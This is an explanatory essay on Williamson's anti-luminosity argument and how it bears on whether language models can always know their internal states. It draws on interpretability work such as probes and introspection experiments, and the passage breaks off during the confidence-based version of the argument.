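# Can a language model always know its own internal states? The anti-luminosity argument applied to models

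## What luminosity means, and what it would be for a language model

Luminosity is a term from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are. Pain is a standard candidate, since it is hard to imagine someone in pain who could not tell by attending to how they feel. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the word this sense, and in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) he argued that almost no condition is luminous, pain included. Williamson was writing about people, but his question also arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers and users now ask these systems about their internal states and need to know how far to trust the answers.

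### Conditions, cases and being in a position to know

Williamson defines luminosity in terms of cases. A case is a subject at a time in a possible situation. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, describes it as a possible world with a designated subject and a designated time. A woman sitting on her porch at dawn is in one case, and a second later she is in another. There is also a case in which she stayed in bed that dawn, although it never happened.

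A condition is something that holds or fails to hold in each case. Philosophers usually specify it with a clause such as "that one feels cold", in which "one" picks out the subject of the case and the present tense picks out its time. The definition then runs:

*A condition C is luminous if and only if, in every case in which C holds, the subject is in a position to know that C holds.*

A subject can be in a position to know something without knowing it. Duncan's *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home* gives the example of a distracted person who fails to notice her pain. She is still in a position to know about it, because attending to it would settle the matter. But being able to find something out is not enough. Someone in a windowless room can find out whether it is raining, but she is not yet in a position to know, because she has to leave the room first. De Rizzo's *Luminous, Ergo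 Bright Beliefs* (2025) quotes Williamson's requirement that "no obstacle" stand between the subject and the knowledge. So if a subject is in a position to know something and has done what she can to settle the question, she knows it.

The definition covers every case in which the condition holds, including merely possible ones, so one counterexample refutes a claim of luminosity and no number of successes can prove it. A counterexample to the luminosity of feeling cold would be a woman who feels cold but is not in a position to know it. A woman who mistakenly believes that she feels cold is not a counterexample, because the definition covers only cases in which the condition holds.

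Most conditions are clearly not luminous. Duncan cites having more than 150,000 hairs on one's head, and Berker cites having hands, since someone blind and paralysed might have them without being in a position to know it. Duncan says that even desiring revenge is not luminous, because people delude themselves about such desires. The serious candidates are conditions like being in pain, feeling cold, having it look to one as though something is purple, or believing a given proposition. Williamson uses feeling cold because it seems to have about as good a chance of being luminous as any non-trivial condition, a reason Jenkins (2018) quotes in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*.

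The qualification "non-trivial" sets aside conditions that hold in every case, such as that one exists, and conditions that hold in none. An impossible condition is luminous by default, because there is no case in which it holds and one is not in a position to know it. A condition that holds in every case may be luminous too, though Jenkins adds that this depends on it having a simple, tautological description. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, also notes eternal conditions, which always hold if they ever do. Williamson's main argument needs a condition that comes or goes over time, so it does not apply directly to eternal conditions. He regards any remaining luminous conditions as curiosities.

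### Why the idea attracts

René Descartes gave the idea its classic statement in 1641, when he defined thought as everything within us that we are immediately aware of. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that the mind of an infant in the womb has the power of thought without being aware of it. Descartes answered that the mind, considered as a thinking thing, cannot contain anything it is unaware of. The infant, he maintained, is aware of its thoughts when it has them but forgets them because they leave no impression in memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) traces this exchange and the view that followers such as Louis de la Forge and Nicolas Malebranche took from it.

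*Transparency of Mind*, an essay by the historian of philosophy Gary Hatfield, separates two claims that both go by the name of transparency. The first is that we are aware of all our mental states, and the second is that our knowledge of them is incorrigible. Descartes came close to the second when he wrote, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness*, "I seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed. This cannot be false." Scholars still dispute how strong a thesis he held. Luminosity descends from the first claim. It is weaker than Descartes's version in one way, because it requires only that a distracted person in pain be able to know they are in pain, but stronger in another, because being aware of a state might fall short of knowing about it. De Rizzo observes that if awareness is enough for knowledge, Descartes is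 committed to the luminosity of thoughts.

In *Cognitive homelessness*, his first paper on the subject, Williamson describes a recurrent wish among philosophers for a "cognitive home", a realm in which nothing is hidden. The wish comes partly from ideas about rationality. Being rational seems to mean doing the best one can with what one has, and Berker points out that it would be odd to call a belief irrational because of something the believer could not discover on reflection. Srinivasan writes that if Williamson is right, rationality, evidence, obligation and sameness of meaning are not luminous, and neither are pain and cold.

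### The inside of a language model

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program generates everything a chatbot writes by repeatedly drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

The computation passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on which of their internal contents models can put into words, describes how these layers work. At each token the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer takes as input and updates. In the first layer the vector encodes little more than which token is present. By the last layer it contains what the model needs for its prediction.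 From here on, "activation" means the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token.

A fixed matrix W turns the final activation h into a list of scores, z = Wh, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. The output probability of token *i* is then

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

so that every probability is positive and they all sum to one. Output probabilities are easy to confuse with numbers in the generated text. A model that writes "I am 90 per cent sure" has produced some tokens, among them a numeral, and the probability that it gave to its answer may have been quite different. When Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something, they build it on output probabilities.

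Researchers can often find directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Given such a vector v, one can measure how far any activation a points in its direction, for instance by computing a·v / |v|. In another experiment Lindsey asked a model to think about aquariums while it wrote out an unrelated sentence, and measured how closely its activations aligned with a vector for aquariums.

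A probe does a similar job with labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text by whether it has some property, and fits a vector w and a number b so that w·a + b is high where the property is present and low where it is absent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts probing among the popular methods for working out what a system represents. A successful probe lets the researcher, not the model, learn that an activation carries certain information. It does not show that the model uses that information.

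Alignment with a vector and the score of a probe are both matters of degree. To turn either into a condition, which holds or fails, one can set a threshold, such as that the alignment with the aquarium vector at a certain layer is above 5. One can also use a looser description, such as "that one is representing aquariums", and accept that its boundary is vague, like that of feeling cold.

The notion of a case applies easily to a language model, with the model as the subject and its processing of one token in one stretch of text as the time. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and would be in the activations, from dispositional ones, which would be in the weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. Williamson's question applies most directly to occurrent states. Having eighty layers is a condition that never changes while a model runs, so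 it resembles Srinivasan's eternal conditions, and no series of cases in which it gradually ceases to hold can test it. It is a poor candidate for luminosity anyway, since a model would ordinarily have to learn its number of layers from text about itself.

### Being in a state, believing it and knowing it

Suppose that a model's activations are strongly aligned with the aquarium vector. The model is in that state whether or not anyone asks about it. Whether the model also believes that it is representing aquariums, or is at least disposed to report this when asked, is a separate question, and so is whether it knows this.

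Each can occur without the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of representations that models can report and a much larger volume of processing that they cannot. Reports can also occur without the state. Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack. And a report can match the state without depending on it. In the aquarium experiment, the prompt included the instruction to think about aquariums, so a model could describe its state correctly just by repeating the instruction. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that description.

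Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must be internal, so that the model does not simply infer the state from text it has already written. And the report must derive from a representation of the state as a state of the model. Lindsey illustrates the last criterion by imagining that someone asks a model what it is thinking about, then stimulates the neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would have anyway, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is true, but the model recognised nothing about itself before finishing it. Lindsey did not test directly for such a representation, but several of the experiments offer indirect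 evidence of it. In these, Lindsey added a concept's vector to a model's activations and then asked the model about its state.

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a different test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. By their definition, a model introspects only if its way of learning about an internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

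Neither definition defines knowledge. On Williamson's view, knowledge requires safety from error, so a report might satisfy all of Lindsey's criteria on one occasion and still not express knowledge, if the model could easily have been wrong. In another respect luminosity is more permissive than introspection, since it requires only that the subject be in a position to know, by any route. A model that worked out its state from its own earlier sentences would fail Lindsey's test, yet it might know what state it was in. But the state may have passed by the time the model has written enough sentences to reason from, and a luminous state has to be knowable while it lasts.

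De Rizzo calls a condition "bright" if, whenever it holds, the subject is in a position to believe that it holds. Since knowing something involves believing it, every luminous condition is bright. But a bright condition need not be luminous, because a model might always be able to form the right belief about a state without that belief being secure enough to count as knowledge.

All of this assumes that a language model can believe and know things, which is controversial. Hofweber and colleagues argue that we can't conclude that models have beliefs just because they seem to know the capital of France. Something can carry information without knowing anything, as tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife. A deeper obstacle, in their view, is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained to predict text are defective only if they predict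 it badly. They answer that developers usually train models further on human ratings, and that where raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. On this account, a model trained only on text may lack beliefs that its fine-tuned version has.

The argument is more persuasive for beliefs about France than for a model's beliefs about itself. A rater can look up the capital of France but cannot see the model's activations, so ratings do little to make the model's beliefs about them accurate. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind and which he is willing to attribute even to a thermostat. For the sake of argument, though, it is best to grant models both beliefs and knowledge, including about themselves. If models know nothing, then no condition that ever holds of a model is luminous for it, and Williamson's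 argument is not needed to settle the question.

The answer also bears on a dispute about justification. Access internalism is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* contrasts it with mentalism, the view that justification depends on the believer's mental life, whether or not she has access to all of it. Berker remarks that most internalists are committed to some claim of luminosity. The first question, then, is whether there is any internal state that a language model is always in a position to know it is in. If there is none, the second is how that affects the demand that justification be accessible and the hope that models can always report what they represent.

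## The argument from gradual change

Williamson tested luminosity on the feeling of cold. He imagined someone who feels freezing at dawn and hot at noon, and who warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one moment to the next. If feeling cold were luminous, he argued, she would still feel cold at noon.

### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, and by noon she feels hot. She warms up so gradually that she is not aware of any change in her feelings over a thousandth of a second. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it. Her confidence that she feels cold falls over the morning, and by noon she firmly believes that she no longer does.

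Now divide the morning into milliseconds. If dawn is at six, there are 21.6 million of them. Let c_0 be her case at dawn, c_1 her case a millisecond later, and so on up to c_n, her case at noon. The argument uses four claims, of which the first two apply to every i from 0 up to n − 1:

- Luminosity: if she feels cold in c_i, then she knows in c_i that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows in c_i that she feels cold, then she feels cold in c_{i+1}.
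- Cold at dawn: she feels cold in c_0.
- Not cold at noon: she does not feel cold in c_n.

The definition of luminosity uses "is in a position to know", but the luminosity claim here can use "knows" because she is attending so closely that the two coincide on this morning.

The four claims cannot all be true. She feels cold in c_0, at dawn, so by luminosity she knows in c_0 that she feels cold. By the margin-for-error premise, she then feels cold in c_1. By luminosity again, she knows in c_1 that she feels cold, so she feels cold in c_2. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that she feels cold in c_n, at noon, but in the story she does not feel cold then. The claims about dawn and noon are part of the story, so either luminosity or the margin-for-error premise must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity.

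Luminosity would fail in c_k, the last case in which the woman feels cold. She does not feel cold in c_{k+1}, so by the margin-for-error premise she does not know in c_k that she feels cold, even though she does feel cold and is attending as hard as she can. Srinivasan calls such cases "liminal". Weatherson (2004) likewise notes in *Luminous Margins* that the counterexamples this argument produces are always borderline cases. The argument is compatible with the woman knowing at dawn that she is freezing. But a luminous condition has to be knowable in every case in which it holds, so one borderline failure is enough to show that feeling cold is not luminous.

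Some readers may doubt that anyone can make up her mind in a millisecond. Berker answers that the intervals can be longer, as long as the number of cases stays the same, and that the warmth can rise in small steps so that the feeling she judges stays constant during each case. At one second per case the warming would take 250 days, though far fewer steps would be enough if each were still too small for her to notice.

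### Why this is not a sorites paradox

The argument looks like the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. One version starts from the premise that losing a single hair never makes a person bald. If someone with a full head of hair loses the hairs one at a time, it seems to follow that they are still not bald when none are left. The corresponding premise for the cold morning would be that if she feels cold in c_i, she feels cold in c_{i+1}. Almost all philosophers agree that something is wrong with premises of this kind, but they disagree about what it is. If the margin-for-error premise were only a sorites premise in different words, it would be no reason to give up luminosity.

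Williamson's answer, as Weatherson presents it, depends on the word "knows". Sorites premises form a chain from dawn to noon on their own, because each begins where the one before ended. Margin-for-error statements need luminosity to connect them, because one ends with "she feels cold" and the next begins with "she knows that she feels cold". Without luminosity, the margin-for-error statements can all be true on a morning that starts cold and ends hot.

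The argument also works if "cold" is not vague. Srinivasan supposes that someone feels cold if and only if she has at least 100 units of a certain feeling. When the woman drops from exactly 100 units to slightly less, she stops feeling cold, so the sorites premise is false at that point, but the margin-for-error premise is no less plausible. Similarly, there is a precise boundary when someone judges by eye whether a tree is at least 20 metres tall. If the tree is exactly 20 metres tall and she judges that it is tall enough, she is right but does not know it, because she would have judged the same of a tree a millimetre shorter.

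Wong (2008), in *What Williamson's anti-luminosity argument really is*, holds that Williamson's margin-for-error premise is soritical. He derives it from the claims that whoever knows she feels cold does feel cold, and that whoever feels cold in one case feels cold in the next. The second claim is a sorites premise, so Wong would reject the margin for error and keep luminosity. Srinivasan replies that this is only one way to argue for the margin-for-error premise, and an obviously bad one. Williamson supports it with a safety condition on knowledge, which Wong's derivation leaves out.

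Wong's complaint still has some merit. If feeling cold is luminous, then on this morning the woman knows that she feels cold exactly when she does, and the margin-for-error premise is equivalent to the sorites premise. A defender of luminosity will therefore treat Williamson's premise as a sorites premise. But the equivalence depends on luminosity, so it cannot be an independent reason to believe in luminosity.

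### From safety to a margin for error

Many people find the margin-for-error premise obvious when they first meet it, but Berker warns against resting the argument on this reaction. Someone who finds luminosity more obvious can reject the premise instead. It also seems obvious that one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so intuitions about vague words in neighbouring cases are poor evidence, and the premise needs other support.

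Williamson looks for that support in safety, the requirement that a belief which counts as knowledge could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names him, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as its foremost defenders. Berker illustrates the requirement with a lottery ticket. Someone decides out of sheer pessimism that her ticket will lose, and it does. She did not know that it would, because the balls could easily have bounced differently and she would have believed the same thing. In terms of cases, the requirement runs:

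*A subject knows in a case that a condition holds only if, in every sufficiently similar case in which she believes that it holds, it does hold.*

A refined version counts only similar cases in which she forms her belief on a similar basis. The mistake that someone might have made by trusting a rumour then does not prevent her from gaining knowledge by looking.

Safety alone does not yield the margin-for-error premise. Safety only rules out false beliefs in similar cases, while the premise requires the condition to hold in the next case, whatever the subject believes there. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. She then has no false belief at any point in the morning. Nothing said so far rules out that her belief in the last cold case is safe, even though she does not feel cold in the next. *Luminosity Everywhere*, a 2006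 blog post, argues on similar grounds that Williamson's safety principle does not establish that any state is non-luminous. The principle does not establish this even for the fact that it is raining outside, which is plainly not luminous.

One remedy would be to strengthen safety, so that knowledge requires the condition to hold in all very similar cases, whether or not the subject believes in those cases that it does. Weatherson calls this "content-safety", and the epistemologist Jonathan Vogel calls a nearly identical requirement "strong reliability". It directly implies the margin-for-error premise, but Weatherson and Vogel both consider it too strong. One of Berker's examples shows why. Someone looks at a green leaf and believes that she is seeing a green leaf. The leaf could easily have been brown, but then she would not have believed that it was green, so this possibility should not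 prevent her from knowing.

Weatherson adds that content-safety is too weak in other cases. A man who guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438 is right, but he does not know that the sum is 438. Content-safety cannot explain why, because the sum is 438 in every possible case. Weatherson prefers "belief-safety", which requires the belief itself to be true in all similar cases. Weatherson identifies the belief with the part of the brain that holds it. The man is bad at carrying hundreds, so the same part of his brain could easily have held the false belief that the sum is 338.

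The argument therefore lacks a link between what the woman believes in one case and what she believes in the next. The simplest link would be that if she believes in c_i that she feels cold, she still believes it in c_{i+1}. Together with safety, this would give the margin-for-error premise. But it is a sorites premise about belief, and it must fail somewhere, because she believes at dawn that she feels cold and no longer believes it at noon. Berker predicts that any other principle meant to supply this link will also be implausible.

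Srinivasan disagrees. She closes the gap with an empirical premise about creatures like us, whose beliefs do not come and go at random. The premise is that if someone believes something in one situation, they have some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. Her example is a jar of 1,000 marbles. Someone who looks at it and believes that it holds a lot of marbles will be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, seen from the same distance in the same light, even if they do not form the belief the second time.

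On the cold morning, suppose that the woman believes in c_i that she feels cold. Her situation in c_{i+1} is very similar, so she has some disposition there to believe that she feels cold, even if she has just stopped believing it. Srinivasan infers that she could easily have gone on believing it. In other words, there is a possible case d, sufficiently similar to c_i, in which her feelings are exactly what they are in c_{i+1} and she believes that she feels cold. The margin-for-error premise follows in four steps:

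1. Suppose that she knows in c_i that she feels cold. Then she believes it in c_i.
2. So there is a sufficiently similar case d in which she has the feelings of c_{i+1} and believes that she feels cold.
3. By safety, her belief in d is true, so she feels cold in d.
4. Whether she feels cold depends only on her feelings, and these are the same in d and c_{i+1}. So she feels cold in c_{i+1}.

Case d does not have to occur on the actual morning. Even if the woman happens to drop her belief at exactly the right millisecond, she could easily have kept it a moment too long, and safety excludes that kind of luck. The pessimist likewise does not know that her ticket will lose, even though it does.

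Williamson traces the margin for error to our limited powers of discrimination. We cannot tell two nearly identical sensations apart, so we cannot reliably judge that one is cold and the other is not. Srinivasan thinks dispositions are a better basis for the margin, partly because telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A person may hear that French and German sound different without knowing which is French. A defender of luminosity could also insist that we can discriminate between our own feelings without limit. To resist Srinivasan's version, the defender must claim that in the first moment of no longer feeling cold, the woman has no disposition at all to believe that she feels cold.

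### Objections to the link between neighbouring beliefs

Berker rejects a link very like Srinivasan's. If the woman could always be slightly warmer and still believe that she feels cold, then by repeating the step, she could feel as if she were at the centre of the sun and still believe that she feels cold. Berker doubts that such a being is possible, because its beliefs would be too far out of line with its experiences.

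Srinivasan replies that repeating the step requires further principles, because her own principle starts only from cases on the actual morning. She also sees nothing absurd in the result. Someone might feel extremely hot and believe that she feels cold after prolonged psychological priming, or because a philosophical theory has taught her to distrust her own impressions. Such a case would be very unlike the cold morning, so it would not undermine anyone's ordinary knowledge of feeling cold. As she points out, Berker seems to assume a constitutive connection between feelings and beliefs about them, which would prevent the two from differing greatly. Her argument from outright belief assumes that there is no such connection, and she has a separate argument, from degrees of confidence, that applies if there is one.

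In a more technical objection, Vanrie (2020) contends in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument* that a crucial step in the version with outright belief treats sufficient similarity as transitive. It is not transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one. Such a slip would most likely occur in the move from c_i to d. c_{i+1} is very similar to c_i, and d is very similar to c_{i+1}, but it does not follow that d is very similar to c_i. Shorter intervals can bring c_{i+1} as close to c_i as one likes, but they do not reduce the remaining difference between a woman who has dropped the belief and one who has kept it.

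Srinivasan's argument therefore works only if the woman could very easily have kept the belief a moment longer. That is plausible if her belief depends on a difference too small for her to notice. But it is a further claim about her psychology, which does not follow from the similarity of one millisecond to the next.

Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, defends the argument by distinguishing more sharply between a belief and the disposition underlying it. The two can end at different points in the series of cases, so the belief can end abruptly without creating a sorites paradox. Larrauri Pertierra argues that those who reject this view must either equate dispositions with beliefs or deny that the two are related, and that both options make it too easy for a belief to count as safe.

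### Does knowledge require safety?

Vogel accepts that knowledge requires safety, but his version is weaker than Williamson's. It requires only that the condition not be false in similar cases where the subject believes it holds. The difference matters only if there are cases in which it is neither true nor false that the condition holds. Suppose that for a stretch in the middle of the morning, it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. In the last case before that stretch, she feels cold and believes it. If she had still believed it a millisecond later, her belief would have been neither true nor false. She therefore does not know that she feels cold by Williamson's standard, but she may by Vogel's.

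Vogel supports his standard with the example of a baseball umpire, who calls a pitch a strike if, roughly, it passed through the zone in front of the batter, and a ball if it missed. This umpire is right about every pitch that a television replay can settle, however close. Occasionally he calls a ball on a pitch that is too close to call even on replay. Vogel's intuition is that the umpire still knows about all the clear cases. Srinivasan does not share this intuition, because she thinks that if a pitch was not in fact a ball, the pitcher can fairly complain of a mistake, even if nobody could blame the umpire for it.

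She also uses another of Vogel's examples against him. An urn contains some chips that are perfectly red and others that are borderline red. Someone believes that the next chip drawn at random will be red, and the chip drawn is perfectly red. Vogel agrees that this person did not know the chip would be red. But his own standard would allow them to know, because at worst they could have drawn a borderline chip, and it is neither true nor false that such a chip is red.

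Intuitions about umpires may be too weak to settle this, but Vogel's standard can protect a condition from the argument only if there are middle cases, where it is neither true nor false that the condition holds. A condition with a sharp cut-off, such as 100 units of feeling, has no such cases, so the two standards agree. Even when there are middle cases, his standard doesn't help a subject who could easily have kept her belief through all of them and into the cases where it is false.

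Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety in any sense that would help Williamson. Rohrbaugh and Neta (2004), in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, argue that, depending on how the requirement is read, it is either plainly true but no help to Williamson or false. Conee (2005), in *The comforts of home*, also rejects the requirement. Comesaña (2005), in *Unsafe knowledge*, offers a counterexample to safety as Sosa defines it and finds that Sosa's later refinements do not avoid it.

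Although Berker defends luminosity, he finds the counterexamples to safety from Rohrbaugh and Neta, Conee, and Comesaña unconvincing. Each needs two sufficiently similar cases, one in which the subject knows something and another in which she falsely believes it. In every example, he says, it is unclear either that she knows in the first case or that the two cases are similar enough. Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that the examples by Comesaña and by Neta and Rohrbaugh show that the subject risked error just before she formed her belief, not that she formed it unsafely. Someone who was nearly handed a broken watch but got a working one can still read the time from it safely. But Bogardus then offers a different counterexample, which he thinks succeeds. Safety is therefore a reasonable but contested premise, and anyone who rejects it can also reject the margin for error.

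Barz's *Luminosity Guaranteed* sets out a version of the argument that avoids this dispute. This version assumes neither that knowledge requires safety nor that the margin-for-error premise is true. Its intended conclusion is that someone can feel cold, attend as carefully as possible and believe on that basis that she feels cold, and still not believe it safely.

Barz assumes that there is a last case in which the subject feels cold, and that the subject's beliefs match his feelings perfectly, so he believes he feels cold in that case and stops believing it in the next. But he cannot distinguish the two sensations, so he might well have still believed he felt cold in the next case. He would have formed that false belief in the same way, by introspection, in a case extremely similar to the last cold one. His true belief in the last cold case is therefore unsafe.

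Barz's version has a weaker conclusion. Someone who thinks that unsafe beliefs can be knowledge may accept it and still believe in luminosity. But if the conclusion is right, careful attention does not make our beliefs about our own feelings immune to luck. That matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a subject's reports about itself, whether or not those reports express knowledge. Barz does not endorse the argument in the end, because he thinks that certain beliefs contain the experiences they are about and that these beliefs are always safe.

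### Which cases are similar enough?

Every version described so far relies on judging that two cases are similar enough for a mistake in one to count against the belief in the other. Williamson offers no formula for judging this, and he concedes that judgements of similarity are bound up with judgements about who knows what. Stewart Cohen, another critic Srinivasan discusses, objects that the argument is therefore circular. To judge that c_{i+1} is relevantly similar to c_i, we may already have to judge that a possible mistake in c_{i+1} would deprive the woman of knowledge in c_i. Since she could easily make such a mistake, this amounts to assuming the margin-for-error premise.

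Srinivasan accepts that the judgements depend on each other but denies that this ruins the argument. She says this circularity would be vicious only if the defender of luminosity had been willing from the start to deny that the two cases are similar. Few people without a theory to protect would say that a woman's situation differs importantly from her situation a millisecond later, when she can detect no change in it.

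A defender of luminosity can reply that the two beliefs would have different bases. In the last cold case, the woman believes that she feels cold because she does feel cold. If she still believed it a millisecond later, her belief would have to rest on something else. Weatherson's discussion of perception suggests what is wrong with this reply. Suppose someone sees a leopard in the distance and correctly believes that a leopard is nearby, but the region also has several cheetahs with a rare mutation that makes them look like leopards. If she had seen one of these cheetahs, she would have mistaken it for a leopard. One could count her belief as safe by saying that a belief caused by a cheetah has a different basis from one caused by a leopard. But Weatherson objects that if such differences always made cases dissimilar, the safety requirement would have no force. The defender of luminosity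 therefore needs to explain why a difference in cause should make cases dissimilar when the belief is about a feeling but not when it is about a leopard.

According to Srinivasan, an opponent of her argument who grants that knowledge requires safety must accept either that our beliefs do not follow the coarse dispositions they seem to follow, or that one millisecond of a slow morning is not very similar to the next. She does not claim that this will persuade a determined opponent.

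### How far the argument reaches

The argument needs a series of cases that starts where a condition holds and ends where it does not, with steps too small for the subject to notice. Berker shows that such a series is easy to construct for other conditions. An agonising pain can subside until it is gone. Someone's eyesight can blur until there no longer appears to be a computer on the desk. A speaker can start to use two synonyms with slightly different tones and gradually come to apply them to different things. Even a rational belief can gradually become irrational.

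The argument does not apply to trivial and eternal conditions, which never change over a series. It also would not apply to a condition that switches on and off without depending on anything that changes gradually. But a sharp boundary is not enough to exempt a condition. In the example of the 100 units, the condition either holds or fails at each moment, yet the argument still applies because the condition depends on a feeling that fades gradually.

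A subject could also escape the argument if her beliefs changed exactly at the boundary and she had no disposition to err beyond it. Srinivasan grants that such creatures are possible but thinks they are beside the point, because the interesting question is whether we are luminous. Williamson likewise says that his cases are "physically and psychologically feasible". But Srinivasan's version rests on an empirical claim about how human beliefs behave, so extending it to a different kind of believer requires evidence that that believer's beliefs behave the same way.

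Weatherson instead thinks the argument succeeds for every state that can occur without an accompanying belief about that state. This includes knowledge, since one can know where to buy the best Guinness without knowing that one knows it. He thinks the exceptions may include a few feelings.

Jenkins argues that even if the argument works for all mental states, it does not cover mental events and processes. A belief is a state that a person is in for a while, whereas events and processes happen, and they make up the stream of consciousness. His example of an event is judging that something is so, which differs from other ways of accepting a claim, such as supposing it or assuming it for practical purposes. Jenkins suggests that an act of acceptance is a judgement because the person takes herself to be judging. If so, she cannot judge without believing that she is judging, and he finds it plausible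 that she thereby knows it. This would lead to an infinite regress if knowing it required a second judgement about the first, but people can come to know things without consciously judging them to be so.

Jenkins's example of a process is deliberation. Someone trying to work out the quickest way home judges that the train would take thirty minutes and the bus an hour. If she loses track of what she is doing halfway through, then according to Jenkins she is no longer deliberating, even if she keeps thinking about buses. He acknowledges that people say things like "I spent five minutes staring at the map before I remembered that I was trying to find the way home", which suggests that deliberation can continue unnoticed. He again replies that what someone is doing when she deliberates depends partly on what she thinks she is doing. He claims only that judging and deliberating are plausible candidates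 for being luminous, and that Williamson's argument does not rule them out.

The difference between states and processes seems to matter less here than Jenkins suggests. A person deliberating about her route home can drift gradually into thinking about her plans for the evening, so deliberation appears to fade much as feeling cold does. The argument would fail for deliberation if taking oneself to be deliberating were part of deliberating. A defender of luminosity could make a similar claim about some states. Berker and Weatherson both take seriously the possibility that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are tied in this way, so that a person who attends carefully cannot have the belief without the feeling.

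## Whether a built-in tie between a state and belief in it saves luminosity

If feeling and belief are tied like this, the woman on the cold morning never falsely believes that she feels cold, and this is not due to luck. Philosophers call such a tie a constitutive connection, because being in the state consists partly in believing, on reflection, that one is in it. Berker bases his defence of luminosity on the possibility of such a connection, and Weatherson, Hannes Leitgeb and Murali Ramachandran have given similar replies to Williamson.

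### The premise that the tie blocks

Some versions of the connection are very demanding. Weatherson suggests that a single brain state might be both the feeling of cold and the belief that one feels cold. Berker needs much less:

*Once a subject has done all she can to settle the question, she believes that she feels cold only if she really does feel cold.*

Srinivasan discusses a stronger version that replaces "only if" with "if and only if". It adds that a careful subject who feels cold will believe that she does.

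Even the weaker version blocks Srinivasan's derivation of the margin-for-error premise from safety, because it rules out case d when the actual case is c_k, the last case in which the woman feels cold. In d, she would have a false belief about her own feelings after attending to them as hard as she could, and the connection makes that impossible. Without d, nothing makes her belief in c_k unsafe. The margin-for-error premise then has no support at that step, so luminosity can still hold.

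The connection rules out false belief only for a subject who attends carefully. If the woman's attention could easily have slipped, she might still have a false belief in a nearby case. A defender of luminosity would have to say that a careless belief doesn't count against an attentive one because the two have different bases.

Berker expects beliefs about feelings to be special, and he explains why by comparing them with beliefs about the weather. Someone who attends all morning to whether the air outside is below a certain temperature might stop believing that it is at the exact moment it rises to that temperature, but only by luck, because people sense temperature imprecisely. Berker agrees that Williamson's argument works here. It would work equally well for feeling cold if introspection were an inner sense as imprecise as the outer ones. But few defenders of luminosity think that people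 learn about their feelings by observing them in this way.

Berker also uses an example to argue that there are limits on how far beliefs and experiences can diverge. Ernest Sosa once described a man whose beliefs are coherent but whom a group of demons has given experiences wildly at odds with them. The man believes that he has a splitting headache but feels no pain. He believes that there is a black cube of coal in front of him, but his visual experience is of a round white snowball. Berker thinks that no such man is possible, and that any explanation of why will appeal to something like a constitutive connection. He acknowledges that, even if he is right, ruling out such a wholesale mismatch does not settle whether a belief can outlast a feeling by a millisecond, which is what the cold morning example depends on.

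He argues that Williamson cannot simply assume that the tie doesn't exist, since people usually believe in luminosity because they believe in a tie of this kind. He does not claim to have proved that there is one. Williamson would also have to rule out a separate tie for each condition. Many internalists, for example, find it plausible that someone who has reflected fully cannot be wrong about what it is rational for her to believe.

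Srinivasan thinks Berker gets the history backwards. She writes that philosophers often adopted constitutive accounts of self-knowledge to vindicate luminosity, so the popularity of these accounts is not evidence for luminosity. The accounts might have other merits, but a defender of luminosity would need to show what these are.

### Almost believing a falsehood

Williamson has a second argument for the margin-for-error premise, designed to work even if a person always stops feeling cold and stops believing they feel cold at the same time. In it, he replaces outright belief with confidence, the degree to which someone relies on a proposition in practical reasoning.

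Confidence in this sense is different from probability. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, illustrate this with an example adapted from Williamson. A bag contains 99 red balls and one black ball. Billy knows this, so he gives a probability of 0.99 to the next ball being red. He buys a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if the ball is black. If he had relied on the ball being red, he would have thought the ticket worthless. He relies instead on the ball *probably* being red, and his confidence that it will be red may be zero.

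Williamson's requirement on confidence, as Srinivasan formulates it, is roughly this:

*A subject knows that a condition holds only if, in every sufficiently similar case in which she is at most slightly less confident that it holds, it does hold.*

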